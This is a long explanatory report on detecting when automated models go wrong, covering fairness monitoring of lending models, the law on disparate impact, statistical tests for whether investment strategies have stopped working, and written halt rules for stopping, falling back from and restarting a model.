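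The same ratio of approval rates can also correspond to very different gaps in refusal rates. Approval rates of 95% and 76% give a ratio of 0.80, and so do rates of 10% and 8%. In the first case, one group's refusal rate is almost five times the other's (24% against 5%), while in the second the refusal rates are nearly equal, at 92% and 90%.

A lender can improve the ratio by treating every group worse. Narla started with a model trained on LendingClub loans that predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest, and applied a standard fix that sets a separate cut-off for each group. The ratio fell to 0.97, but the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income quarter, up from under 4%, when only 20% defaulted. Some of that increase came from a change in how the software weighed the two kinds of error. Still, someone watching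 a dashboard that showed only the ratio would have seen an improvement.

Very small groups cause false alarms too. On criminal-justice data in the same study, one model's gap in error rates was 100 percentage points, the largest possible. The gap fell to 30 points when Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, including one group with a single person. Even a minimum of 30 records is low for a lender, since an approval rate of 50% among 30 people has a margin of error of 18 percentage points.

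A better trigger fires only when the ratio's interval excludes the lender's usual value and the fall is large enough to matter. The hypothetical lender might set the minimum fall at 0.05. Whether a breach should stop the model or only start an investigation is a separate decision.

### A change in applicants or a fault in the model

A falling ratio doesn't show why group B is getting fewer loans. Here are two ways its approvals could drop from 1,120 to 1,000.

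| Group B | Usual month | Different applicants | Faulty model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants with low debts | 1,200 | 900 | 1,200 |
| Share approved | 72% | 72% | 62% |
| Applicants with high debts | 800 | 1,100 | 800 |
| Share approved | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| Total approved | 1,000 + 120 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the middle case, the lender treats each kind of applicant as before, but more people with high debts are applying. In the last case, the same kinds of people apply, but the model approves fewer of those with low debts. Perhaps a data supplier has changed how it records income from casual work, which is more common in group B.

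The lender can tell them apart by applying this month's approval rates to the usual mix of applicants. That gives 56% in the middle case and 50% in the last one. With dozens of characteristics, it would need a statistical model to reweight the applicants. If the lender has recently retrained its model, it can also run last year's applicants through both versions and compare the decisions.

A lender may have caused a change in its applicants by moving its advertising or through its own past decisions. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, model a lender whose loans can either pay for training that leads to a raise or become a burden that ruins the borrower's credit. A policy that looks like the best compromise on today's applicants can turn out worse for both sides than a fairer one. This happens, for instance, if approving a disadvantaged applicant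 at the lender's break-even point makes that person cheaper to lend to next time than a refusal would. The result depends on how much a repaid loan helps compared with how much a default hurts, which most lenders don't know. Valdrighi and colleagues also find cases where the lender's measured accuracy improves because its applicants have become less creditworthy.

The check also assumes that the model treats debt correctly. If debt predicts repayment poorly in group B, the model was unfair before anything changed, and only checking calibration by group would reveal this.

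### Testing by betting

A lender that checks its approval ratio every day will eventually get a false alarm, for the same reason as with defaults. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, adapt the betting test to this problem. The bettor looks at decisions in pairs, one from each group:

1. Start with $1.
2. Before each pair, stake up to half the money on one group doing better, using only past results to choose the stake.
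3. Win the stake if that group's applicant gets a loan and the other's doesn't, and lose it if the reverse happens. Otherwise nothing changes.
4. Raise an alarm if the money reaches $20.

If the approval rates are equal, wins and losses are equally likely, so the 5% cap on false alarms still holds.

The invented lender's approval rates normally differ by five points, so this version would eventually raise an alarm in ordinary months. Chugg and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance. The bettor makes two bets of 50 cents, one on each group, and pays 5% of the stake every round, so betting is profitable only if the gap is wider than five points.

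With approval rates of 62.5% and 50%, a bettor who knew the best stake would typically reach $20 after about 640 pairs. Group B sends in 100 applications each working day, so this would take less than seven working days. A real bettor would take longer because they have to learn the best stake as they bet, but would probably still need less than a month. At a tenth of the volume, even the ideal bettor would need more than three months.

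The variable stake also reacts faster than the fixed bet after a run of normal months. In simulations where both groups had the same approval rate, this bettor's money stayed around $1 because the stakes shrank when there was nothing to win.

Chugg and colleagues used data on credit defaults, census incomes and health insurance to compare their betting test with an ordinary test repeated on each new batch of decisions. The ordinary test was occasionally faster, but only with a false-alarm rate above 50%. Correcting it for repeated use removed most of the false alarms but made it slower than the betting test. The experiments measured gaps among people with the same true outcome, the equivalent of the gap in wrongful refusals. The researchers could do this because their datasets, unlike a lender's records, included everyone's outcome.

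In principle the test can use random approvals instead, by giving each one the weight of the 100 refusals it stands for. But the stakes would then have to be tiny so that one heavily weighted case couldn't bankrupt the bettor, and the test would probably take too long to be useful. Calibration is easier to test because it requires data only on the borrowers a lender has approved. *Which Loans, Not How Many* cites earlier work that tested calibration this way on credit data.

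### What a simulated shift can show

CUSUM also works on fairness measures, but it has been tested little on them. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of medical risk models, applies it to gaps in error rates between groups and calls this an initial probe. Narla tried it on 21 combinations of model and subject area, including consumer loans, farm loans, exam results and criminal justice.

Each model had first received the fix with separate cut-offs. The monitor then added up any amount by which the gap in favourable predictions exceeded 11 percentage points and raised an alarm when the total passed 10. Partway through, the simulation moved each model's gap steadily back towards its value before the fix, stopping 60% of the way there.

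| Result | Combinations | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm within two steps of launch | 9 | The fix had never brought the gap below 10 points |
| Alarm seven or eight steps into the shift | 5 | The gap had been small and then widened |
| No alarm | 7 | Six never had a gap above 10 points, and one widened too little |

The nine early alarms are the most useful finding, although drift did not cause them. They came from models that were already failing when they went live, including some that an audit would have recorded as improved. A lender that turns on its monitor at launch gets this check without extra work.

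The five alarms during the shift are much weaker evidence. All five models used the same law-school data, so the alarms are closer to one success than five. Narla also chose the size of the shift, so the result shows little more than that the monitor's arithmetic works when a large gap opens. A simulation can reveal a badly set limit and how long a monitor with a given limit takes to react, but not how often real lending models become unfair or whether they do so slowly enough for a monitor to help. As Narla says, the study did not observe drift in a live system.

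The lending models were among those that never triggered an alarm. Their gaps were below 10 points even before the fix, so the simulated shift couldn't have pushed them over the limit.

The monitor's settings strongly affect how quickly it raises an alarm. At the invented lender, the new gap of 12.5 points would add only 1.5 points a month to this monitor's total, so the alarm would take seven months. If the lender instead counted any excess over 7.5 points (its usual gap of five, plus half of the smallest rise it wants to catch), the total would pass 10 in about two months.

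A lender may respond to an alarm with a quick fix, which also needs checking. The separate cut-offs narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 combinations that started with a gap above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 that started below 5 points. For one of the farm-loan models, the gap grew from 0.9 to 3.1 points.

### Shields that change decisions

Unlike a monitor, a fairness shield changes individual decisions while the system is running. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a separate program that receives each applicant's group, the model's recommendation and the penalty for reversing it. The program must bring the gap between groups within a set limit by a deadline, such as the end of the next 100 decisions. It works backwards from the deadline, assigning an infinite penalty to any outcome over the limit, to find the set of reversals with the lowest total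 penalty that is certain to meet the limit.

Suppose the invented lender wants to keep the gap in monthly approval rates to at most 10 percentage points. A shield could meet that limit by reversing either 50 refusals in group B or 200 approvals in group A. If the 50 applicants in group B have a 15% risk of default, approving them costs an expected $200 each, or $10,000. Turning down 200 people in group A with an 11% risk would give up $24,000, so the shield would approve the 50 applicants in group B.

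In tests on four public datasets, models without a shield broke the limit on approval rates in 44% of cases, and shielded models never did. The shield reduced accuracy by less than nine percentage points. When it instead had to equalise approvals among people who deserved them, accuracy fell by between two and about 60 points, depending on the data. That version also needs each person's true outcome after the decision, so it can't be used for refused loan applicants, whose outcomes are never observed.

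The 44% overstates how biased the models were. If 100 decisions are split evenly between two groups and half are approved, the gap in approval rates has a standard error of 10 points. A model that treated both groups identically would therefore break a 10-point limit about a third of the time. Much of the correction made by a shield with a short deadline is for gaps that arise by chance.

It also makes one person's result depend on who applied before them, so two identical applicants can get different answers because one applied when the running gap was close to its limit. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) criticises the earlier design for switching abruptly between doing nothing and taking full control. Its own version reverses decisions at random, with a probability that rises as the gap widens. This is smoother, but most refused applicants would not accept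 a random draw as a reason.

The larger obstacle is that a shield uses group membership to decide who gets a loan, which US law forbids when the groups are defined by race or sex. A lender could still run a shield without letting it change any decisions, and count how many it would have reversed. A jump from five a month to 50 is a clear warning, and easier for managers to picture than a ratio.

### When the lender doesn't know the groups

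All these methods assume that the lender knows which group each applicant belongs to. Outside mortgage lending, US lenders generally may not ask applicants about race. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that data protection law in Europe may prevent firms from collecting such information at all.

A common substitute in the US is to estimate race from surname and address. Suppose the estimate mistakenly puts 400 of group B's 2,000 applicants in group A, and 400 of group A's in group B. If these mistakes are unrelated to creditworthiness, the measured approval rates are 61.9% and 52.5%. The measured ratio is 0.85 instead of the true 0.80, because each estimated group includes applicants from the other.

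But mistakes are often related to creditworthiness. An address-based method misclassifies people in group B who live in mostly group A neighbourhoods, and they may be richer than the rest of their group. If 70% of the 400 misclassified group B applicants get loans, compared with 45% of the rest of group B, the measured ratio is 0.77. So the error can make a lender look more or less fair than it is, and the lender can't tell which from the estimates alone.

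This is a serious problem for judging whether a lender is fair, but less so for detecting change. With the first set of mistakes, the measured ratio would have been 0.94 before the fall and 0.85 after it, instead of 0.92 and 0.80. The drop is smaller but still easy to see, provided the mistakes stay the same. They may change if the lender expands into a new region. Asking a sample of customers to state their group voluntarily, after the decision and separately from their loan file, would show how large the mistakes are.

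### The Upstart monitorship

The best public record of outsiders testing a lending model for fairness is about Upstart, a largely automated loan marketplace. Two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, raised concerns about racial bias because Upstart considered applicants' education. The three parties agreed to appoint the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau says it separately required Upstart to test its model periodically for adverse impact and for accuracy by group.

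The monitor used the three steps of US disparate impact law, under which a neutral practice can be illegal because of its effects. The steps are to determine whether a practice disproportionately hurts a protected group, then whether it meets a legitimate business need, and finally whether the lender could meet that need in a less harmful way.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) found statistically and practically significant differences in approval rates. It treated them as a reason to search for a less discriminatory model, not as a violation in themselves. The monitor found no single variable that acted as a close stand-in for race, but the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2021) acknowledged that such tests can't rule out that several variables do so in combination.

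By September 2022 the monitor had identified an alternative that would probably have worked, but Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was complete. Relman Colfax therefore recommended that Upstart apply the same search to its current and future models. Any outside auditor will face this problem, because a lender can change its model faster than the auditor can test it.

The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement between Relman Colfax and Upstart on how to decide whether a fairer model performs about as well as the original. In its summary of the final report, Relman Colfax again said it had found lower approval rates for Black applicants and a probably viable alternative model that would reduce the difference. Upstart had adopted nearly all the monitor's recommendations, according to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship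 Report* (2024), but it rejected the alternative model. Upstart (2024) objected that the change would compromise accuracy.

That is difficult. Suppose the invented lender finds a model that approves 1,080 people in group B instead of 1,000, still out of 6,000 loans a month, and raises the expected default rate from 4% to 4.1%. The six extra defaults a month cost $48,000, or a little over 1% of profit. But that is only 72 extra defaults over a year, and the yearly total varies by chance with a standard deviation of 53. The lender would be right to say that the new model is expected to cost it $576,000 a year, and the monitor would also be right to say that nobody could tell the two models apart from a year of results.

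If any expected loss of accuracy disqualifies an alternative model, almost none will qualify, because the lender chose its current model for accuracy. If any loss within the margin of error is acceptable, small lenders will have to accept much larger losses than big ones, since their margins are wider. It would be better to agree, before searching for alternatives, on how much profit the lender should give up for a given improvement in fairness. The parties would still argue about the amount, but that is what they really disagree about.

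### The law on disparate impact

US federal law has since moved away from this approach. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in consumer and business credit, and Regulation B implements it. From 1977 the regulation recognised disparate impact, under the name "effects test". A rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed the test and states that the Act does not provide for one.

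Intentional discrimination is still illegal. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, explains that it is also illegal to use neutral criteria as proxies when a lender designs or applies them with the intention of favouring or harming a group. If a lender's monitor uncovers a proxy and the lender keeps using it, the lender might find it harder to deny intent.

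Two lawsuits are challenging the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, DC, arguing that the rule contradicts the Act and that the Bureau skipped required steps. The Alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in federal district court in Boston on 29 October. Rouzer (2026) reports this filing in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, written for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs in the second suit.

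Even if the rule survives, a private borrower can argue in court that the Act itself covers disparate impact. To accept that argument, the court would have to reject the Bureau's reading of the Act, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. Federal agencies are unlikely to bring such cases. Berry's (2026) *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* reports that the Federal Trade Commission ended its enforcement of disparate impact in August.

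Other laws keep disparate impact alive:

- **Housing.** The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers it. The Act applies to mortgages, loans secured on a home and loans for home improvements. In January 2026 the housing department proposed to repeal its own regulation on the subject, but that would not change the Act.
- **State law.** NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that disparate impact may be illegal there. In September, 14 state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending, according to Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*.

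So the hypothetical lender's duties depend on where its customers live and how they use the money. A personal loan for a car may fall only under state law, while one for a new roof may also fall under the Fair Housing Act.

A third lawsuit challenges New Jersey's rule, adopted in December 2025. The Mortgage Bankers Association says the rule lets people challenge a lender using census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, without showing that a gap is large or statistically meaningful. Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that the association argues the safest response for lenders would be to take race into account, which federal law forbids. No court had tested these claims when the suit began in September. If the association describes the rule correctly, its worry about small gaps has some force, because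 the ratio varies widely at a small lender. But a lender can also respond by looking for a less harmful model that ignores race when it makes decisions, as Upstart's monitor proposed.

EU directives on racial equality (2000) and on equal treatment of men and women in goods and services (2004) ban indirect discrimination, which closely resembles disparate impact, and the EU has not retreated from this ban as the United States has from disparate impact. A neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage is illegal unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Neither directive sets a numerical threshold such as four-fifths. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, bans discrimination in consumer credit on further grounds, including nationality, religion, disability and age.

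The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. As adopted in 2024, the Act also lets them process data on ethnicity for this purpose, if strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. For credit scoring, the duty to examine data begins in December 2027.

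## Judging when an investment strategy has stopped working

A losing run is weak evidence that an investment strategy has stopped working. A lender sees thousands of separate outcomes from each month's loans, but a strategy produces only one stream of returns, and most of its movement from month to month is chance.

The usual measure of a strategy's quality is its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above cash divided by the standard deviation of its returns (its volatility). A fund that expects to beat cash by 10% a year with a volatility of 10% has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1. Even while its strategy is working, that fund will do worse than cash in 39% of months and 16% of years. A fund with no edge left has a ratio of 0 and will do worse than cash in half of all months and years.

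Suppose the manager of the first fund initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the strategy has stopped working. One losing year should raise that to 26%. A second in a row should raise it to 52%, which means the strategy is still about as likely to be working as not.

### How many years it takes to tell

After *T* years, a measured annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1/√*T*. Suppose the manager accepts a 5% chance of stopping a sound strategy and wants an 80% chance of stopping a dead one. The 5% requires a margin of 1.645 standard errors and the 80% a further 0.842, so the sound and dead ratios must be 2.487 standard errors apart:

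years needed = (2.487 / difference between the two Sharpe ratios)²

It takes 6.2 years to tell a ratio of 1 from a ratio of 0. The standard error is then 0.40, and the manager stops the strategy if its measured ratio is below 0.34. Telling a ratio of 2 from 0 takes only about 1.5 years. Detecting a fade from 1 to 0.5, which is probably more common than a sudden drop to 0, takes 25 years.

The calculation assumes that returns are independent and roughly normal, that volatility is constant and known, that the edge vanishes on a known date, and that the manager tests once, at the end. Daily data don't shorten the wait, because they improve the estimate of volatility but not of the average return. Checking constantly doesn't help much either. In the betting test described earlier, a bet that a strategy with a ratio of 1 has lost its edge would take about six years on average to reach $20. A higher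 ratio does shorten the wait. A high-speed trading strategy with a ratio of 10 would need only about three weeks.

The manager also has to know the strategy's original ratio. *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion* (Landolfi, 2026) gives a standard error of 0.71 for a ratio of 1 measured over three years, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.7. That formula is deliberately cautious, and with daily data the error is closer to 0.58, which still leaves a wide range. The original estimate is also usually too high, because managers tend to launch whichever strategy did best out of many they tried on past data.

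Outside investors face the same difficulty when they choose managers. In *False (and Missed) Discoveries in Financial Economics*, Harvey and Liu (2020) found that existing statistical methods lack the power to detect managers who outperform. They suggest choosing a hurdle by how many misses an investor will accept for each false discovery, which seems more useful here than the customary 5% significance level.

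### Drawdown limits

Few firms will wait six years, so many use a drawdown limit instead. A drawdown is the fall in a strategy's value from its last peak, and the limit is the drawdown at which the firm cuts back or stops the strategy. The firm should base the limit on the losses that a sound strategy would produce by chance.

Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2017), in *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?*, did this for a strategy whose profits follow a random walk with an upward drift. In a long record, the chance that a sound strategy is now more than *d* below its peak is about e^(−2 × Sharpe ratio × *d*), with *d* measured in units of annual volatility. Setting that to 5% gives a depth of 1.5 divided by the Sharpe ratio. The equivalent limit on a drawdown's length is about 2.14 years divided by the square of the ratio. For a strategy with 10% volatility, the results are roughly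 these:

| Sharpe ratio | Years to tell it from 0 | 5% limit on depth | 5% limit on length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 25 | 30% | 7 years (in a ten-year record) |
| 1 | 6.2 | 15% | 2 years |
| 2 | 1.5 | 7.5% | 6 months |

Most people would give up on a strategy long before its seventh year below its peak. *Two centuries of trend following* (2014) discusses trend following, a strategy of buying what has risen and selling what has fallen, which had made almost nothing since 2011. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.7 typically has drawdowns of two years, and four is not exceptional, though some investors blamed the poor returns on overcrowding. The simulated record also included a much worse stretch in the 1940s.

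These limits apply to a single date. A manager who checks every day gives a sound strategy many chances to breach them, so the better guide is the worst drawdown over the strategy's whole life. Landolfi simulated 20,000 histories to find it. For a ratio of 1 and a volatility of 10%, the figures are:

| Time in use | Typical worst drawdown | Drawdown that one sound strategy in ten exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
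| 1 year | 7.7% | 13.2% |
| 2 years | 10.1% | 16.8% |
| 3 years | 11.6% | 18.9% |
| 5 years | 13.7% | 21.6% |

The limit therefore has to loosen over time. Only one sound strategy in ten falls by 13.2% or more in its first year, but a firm that keeps its limit at 13.2% will stop more than half of its sound strategies within five years. CXO Advisory, summarising simulations by van Hemert, Ganz and colleagues, also recommends loosening the limit over time, and warns that investors may find this hard to accept.

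Drawdown limits are also fairly insensitive. The three-year limit of 18.9% would stop only a little over half of strategies that had no edge from the start. A test of the average return over the same three years, with the same 10% false-alarm rate, would stop about two-thirds. However, the drawdown limit caps the loss and can stop a strategy before the three years are up.

According to Rej and colleagues, a breach has three possible explanations. The strategy may have been unlucky, its Sharpe ratio may be lower than the manager thought, or real returns may be more extreme than the random walk allows. The test can't distinguish bad luck from a lower ratio, but it shows how far to revise the estimate. If the fund with 10% volatility is 20% below its peak, the drawdown is twice its annual volatility. Dividing 1.5 by 2 gives 0.75, the highest Sharpe ratio at which that drawdown is unsurprising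 at the 5% level. That would justify a restriction, such as cutting positions by a quarter, more easily than a halt.

The third explanation is a good reason to simulate returns like the fund's own instead of taking a limit from a standard table. A strategy with small steady gains and occasional large losses has different drawdowns from one with small losses and occasional large gains, even if their Sharpe ratios are identical. Landolfi found that these differences change the depth and length of drawdowns by different amounts, so no single correction to the table is enough.

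### When stop-loss rules help

A stop-loss rule moves money out of a strategy after a set loss and usually moves it back after some sign of recovery. Kaminski and Lo (2014), in *When Do Stop-Loss Rules Stop Losses?*, worked out when this raises the expected return. The change in expected return equals the share of time the money is out, multiplied by the gap between what cash earns and what the strategy would have earned meanwhile. Whether the rule helps depends on how one period's return is related to the next.

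- **Independent returns.** A past loss carries no information about the future, so the rule only removes money from something that is expected to beat cash. If the strategy earns 10% a year more than cash and the rule keeps the fund out 20% of the time, it costs 2 percentage points a year.
- **Reverting returns.** Losses tend to be followed by gains, so the rule sells just before the recovery and costs even more.
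- **Persistent returns.** Losses tend to be followed by further losses, so leaving can pay. With sensible settings, the rule helps if the correlation between one period's return and the next is at least as large as the Sharpe ratio over the same period. An annual ratio of 1 is a monthly ratio of 0.29, so the monthly correlation would have to be at least 0.29.

Kaminski and Lo call 0.29 a significant hurdle. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a rule may still help below it.

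They also considered a strategy that switches between good and bad periods, which is closer to what managers fear. Suppose it beats cash by 10% a year in good periods and trails it by 5% in bad ones. A stop-loss raises the expected return only if more than two-thirds of the time spent out of the strategy falls in bad periods. If the strategy has simply lost its edge and matches cash in bad periods, no stop-loss can raise the expected return. The benefits of stopping it are then lower risk, lower trading costs and the chance to use the money elsewhere.

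Kaminski and Lo tested stop-loss rules on US share futures from 1993 to 2011, with Treasury futures as the safe asset. Rules using short windows mostly lost money. Rules that looked back over months did better, and one version added 1.5% to the return while cutting volatility. But the two researchers tried many combinations of settings and left out trading costs, and the period included two share-price collapses in which Treasuries did well. LeCompte's *Stop-losses on Stock Positions in Depth* summarises a study by Lo and Remorov of individual US shares from 1964 to 2014. In that study, tight daily stops did worse than holding the shares, because of trading costs and a tendency for returns to reverse. Wide ten-day stops only matched holding them, after adjusting for risk.

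### Stop-outs when losses cluster

Firms that allocate money to several portfolio managers often use a stop-out, a loss at which they dismiss the manager. Bailey and López de Prado, in *Stop-outs under serial correlation and the triple penance rule*, show how long a sound manager can take to recover from such a loss. Of sound funds with a Sharpe ratio of 1, only 5% have a cumulative return below *t* − 1.645√*t* after *t* years, in units of annual volatility. A fund on that boundary reaches its lowest point after about eight months, 6.8% below the start if its volatility is 10%, and gets back to the start after 32 months. The recovery therefore takes three times as long as the fall, as it does for any positive Sharpe ratio and any confidence level.

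The formula assumes that each month's return is independent of the others. If bad months tend to follow bad months, skilled managers have deeper and longer losses than it predicts. Bailey and López de Prado estimate that funds that ignore this pattern can understate the possible losses of hedge-fund strategies by as much as 70%, and that some may be firing more than three times as many skilled managers as they intend to.

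This is compatible with Kaminski and Lo's finding that persistence is what makes stopping worthwhile, because the two results concern different decisions. If the correlation between one month's return and the next is 0.3, a loss is a reason to expect a poor next month, so stepping aside for a while can be worthwhile. But the same correlation makes a loss weaker evidence about the manager's skill. It nearly doubles the variance of long-run returns, so telling a ratio of 1 from 0 takes about 11.5 years instead of 6.2. A firm with persistent returns should therefore prefer a temporary cut, with a clear rule for reversing it, over dismissing the manager.

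Part of the problem is how firms measure volatility. They usually scale daily figures up to a year, assuming that returns are independent. In simulations of very long-lasting persistence, Landolfi traced almost all of the extra depth in drawdowns to that scaling. Measuring volatility directly over longer periods would correct much of this, but it requires a longer record.

### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that traded US shares by computer model suffered extraordinary losses while the wider market was fairly calm. The funds didn't publish their positions, so Khandani and Lo reconstructed the week in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007) using a simple strategy of the same general kind. Each day it bought the previous day's losing shares and sold short the winners, in equal amounts.

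Returns on such strategies had shrunk over the years, and funds had borrowed more to make up for it. Khandani and Lo therefore also calculated the results with $8 of positions for every $1 of capital.

| Date | Without extra borrowing | At 8:1 leverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |

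The three-day loss was 7.6 standard deviations, based on the strategy's 2006 volatility. Almost any statistical rule would have indicated that something had broken. Yet without extra borrowing, the strategy lost only 0.43% over the whole week, which was not unusual.

What a fund made of the week depended on when it cut. These results add up the leveraged returns from Tuesday to Friday, as a share of the capital the fund started with:

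| What the fund did | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Kept all its positions | −3.7% |
| Halved them at Wednesday's close | −9.9% |
| Closed them at Wednesday's close | −16.0% |
| Halved them at Thursday's close | −15.6% |
| Closed them at Thursday's close | −27.4% |

Even a carefully derived drawdown limit would have increased the loss. The simulated strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 4.47 in 2006, before trading costs, so the 5% formula gives a limit of 0.34 times annual volatility, or about 11% with leverage. A fund at its peak on Monday evening would have breached that limit on Wednesday. If it had then closed all its positions, it would have lost 16% instead of 3.7%.

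Khandani and Lo argue that one or more large portfolios of this type had to sell quickly, perhaps to cover mortgage losses elsewhere. The selling moved prices against every fund with similar positions. Those funds then cut their own risk, which caused much of Thursday's loss, and prices recovered once the selling stopped. If so, the models hadn't failed, and the stop-loss rules had broken the usual assumption that a fund's own exit doesn't move the price. Selling after a loss may protect a single fund, but many funds selling at once cause further losses.

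The explanation rests on indirect evidence, and Khandani and Lo call it tentative. Khandani and Lo (2011) later examined transactions data in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* and found signs of selling throughout July and a sustained burst on the morning of 6 August. They also concluded that traders who normally absorb such selling had pulled back starting on 8 August. Kane and Enos (2008), in *The Black Swan in Quantitative Equity*, likewise found heavy losses followed by a rebound, but the rebound was weaker and spread over 10 and 13 August. A fund that held a different portfolio through the losses may have recovered much less than the simulation suggests.

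Holding on was also not obviously right at the time. By Thursday night a fund with unchanged positions had lost over a quarter of its capital, so its leverage had risen from 8:1 to about 11:1. Two more days like Thursday would have left it with half its money, and its lenders might have forced it to sell before that. The practical lesson is about the leverage chosen months earlier. At 4:1 the three-day loss would have been under 14%, and far more funds could have waited while someone found out why unrelated models were all losing at once. Kane and Enos report that correlations between portfolios that normally moved independently rose above 80%, which pointed to a common cause such as forced selling.

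### Known faults

All these rules are for cases where the only evidence against a strategy is its returns. If the firm discovers a fault, such as a data feed that has been supplying wrong prices or a change to the model that nobody approved, it should stop the model at once, even if the model is making money. The firm is no longer running the strategy it tested, so the past record that justified the strategy doesn't apply.

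In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued an order against two affiliated advisers at Two Sigma, a large firm that invests by computer model, for leaving known vulnerabilities in their models unaddressed for years. Each agreed to pay a $45 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, according to InvestmentNews' *NYC advisors ignored vulnerabilities in models for four years, fined $90M*. An SEC official said that "doing nothing for years is not the answer". Two Sigma said that it had reported the problem itself in 2023, repaid the clients who lost money and improved its procedures.

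A later case suggests what such a weakness can allow. In September 2025 the SEC charged a former Two Sigma modeller, Jian Wu, with secretly altering at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that the changes made the models copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models while Wu presented them as original. The firm then traded securities in amounts it hadn't intended, which allegedly cost some clients at least $165 million. In a parallel criminal case, *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that Wu made the changes after the firm had approved the models, and received about $23 million in inflated pay. Wu was a fugitive when the charges were announced,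 and no court has tested the allegations.

Watching returns would have been a poor way to detect the unapproved parameter changes. Over 21 months, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate has less than a 40% chance of catching a strategy whose Sharpe ratio has fallen from 1 to 0, and a model that copies good forecasts may not perform badly. A program can instead compare every live model's parameters with the approved version each night, and any difference is conclusive evidence that the model was changed. A firm can also track how closely its models' forecasts agree, since a supposedly original model that begins to match another needs explaining.

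A firm can stop a faulty model without selling everything the model holds. Hurried sales can be costly, as they were in August 2007. The firm can instead block new decisions from the model, keep or gradually reduce existing positions, and return to the last approved version once someone has checked it. A fault that sends wrong orders every second is more urgent and needs the order-level controls that trading firms use.

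### Strategies run by language models

Researchers have begun to test AI agents that use language models to choose investments, with mixed results so far. *StockBench* (2025) gave agents daily prices, company accounts and news over several months, and most struggled to do better than buying and holding the shares. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran models live for 50 days on shares and prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Success in one market didn't carry over to the other, and high scores on general tests of language models didn't reliably mean better trading.

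*When Agents Trade* (2025) reports stronger results from two months of live trading, including a Sharpe ratio of 6.47 for one agent on Tesla shares and 2.45 for another on Bitcoin. But an annual Sharpe ratio measured over two months has a standard error of about 2.45, so the Bitcoin result is only one standard error above zero. The Tesla result is 2.6 standard errors above zero, which would be strong evidence of skill if the researchers had tested only one agent on one asset. If they had tested 20 independent agents with no skill, the chance that at least one would do that well is about 8%. An agent would need a true ratio of about 6 to have an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result in two months.

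Longer tests are also difficult because the language models behind these agents change too quickly. A model may have read about past market events in training, so its results on old data can reflect memory instead of skill, and the only fair test is how it trades after its training ended. But developers replace their models every few months. The agents in these three studies date from 2025, and newer models have already overtaken the ones they used. An agent with a Sharpe ratio of 1 would need 6.2 years on the same model to show that it had an edge, and no commercial model is likely to stay in use that long.

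A fund that uses such an agent should keep the model version and its instructions fixed, and log both with every decision. If the supplier changes the model without notice, the fund has the same problem as if an employee had edited a parameter. It should stop the agent, test the new version, and then restart with a small amount of money, as it would with a new strategy.

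## Setting the halt rule, the fallback and the restart

A monitor can show that a model has probably got worse, but someone still has to decide what to do about it. A firm that leaves this decision until the alarm goes off will make it in a hurry, with sales at stake and the cause unknown. A written halt rule settles most of it in advance:

1. List the known faults that stop the model at once.
2. For every other warning sign, set one level for watch, one for restriction and one for a halt.
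3. Name the people who may stop the model without asking permission.
4. Choose a fallback and test it.
5. Write down what must be true before the model restarts.
6. Rehearse the whole sequence.

### Faults that stop a model at once

Some faults leave nothing to estimate. The invented lender's list might include these:

- The live model differs from the version the lender approved.
- An input is missing or in the wrong units, such as monthly incomes recorded as annual ones.
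- The model is making decisions about a product that nobody approved it for.
- An outsider has gained access to the model or its data.

A program can check for the first three before each day's decisions and stop the model without waiting for anyone. The stop should cover only the decisions the fault affects. If one supplier's data are wrong and cover a tenth of applicants, the lender can send those applicants to the fallback and let the model decide the rest.

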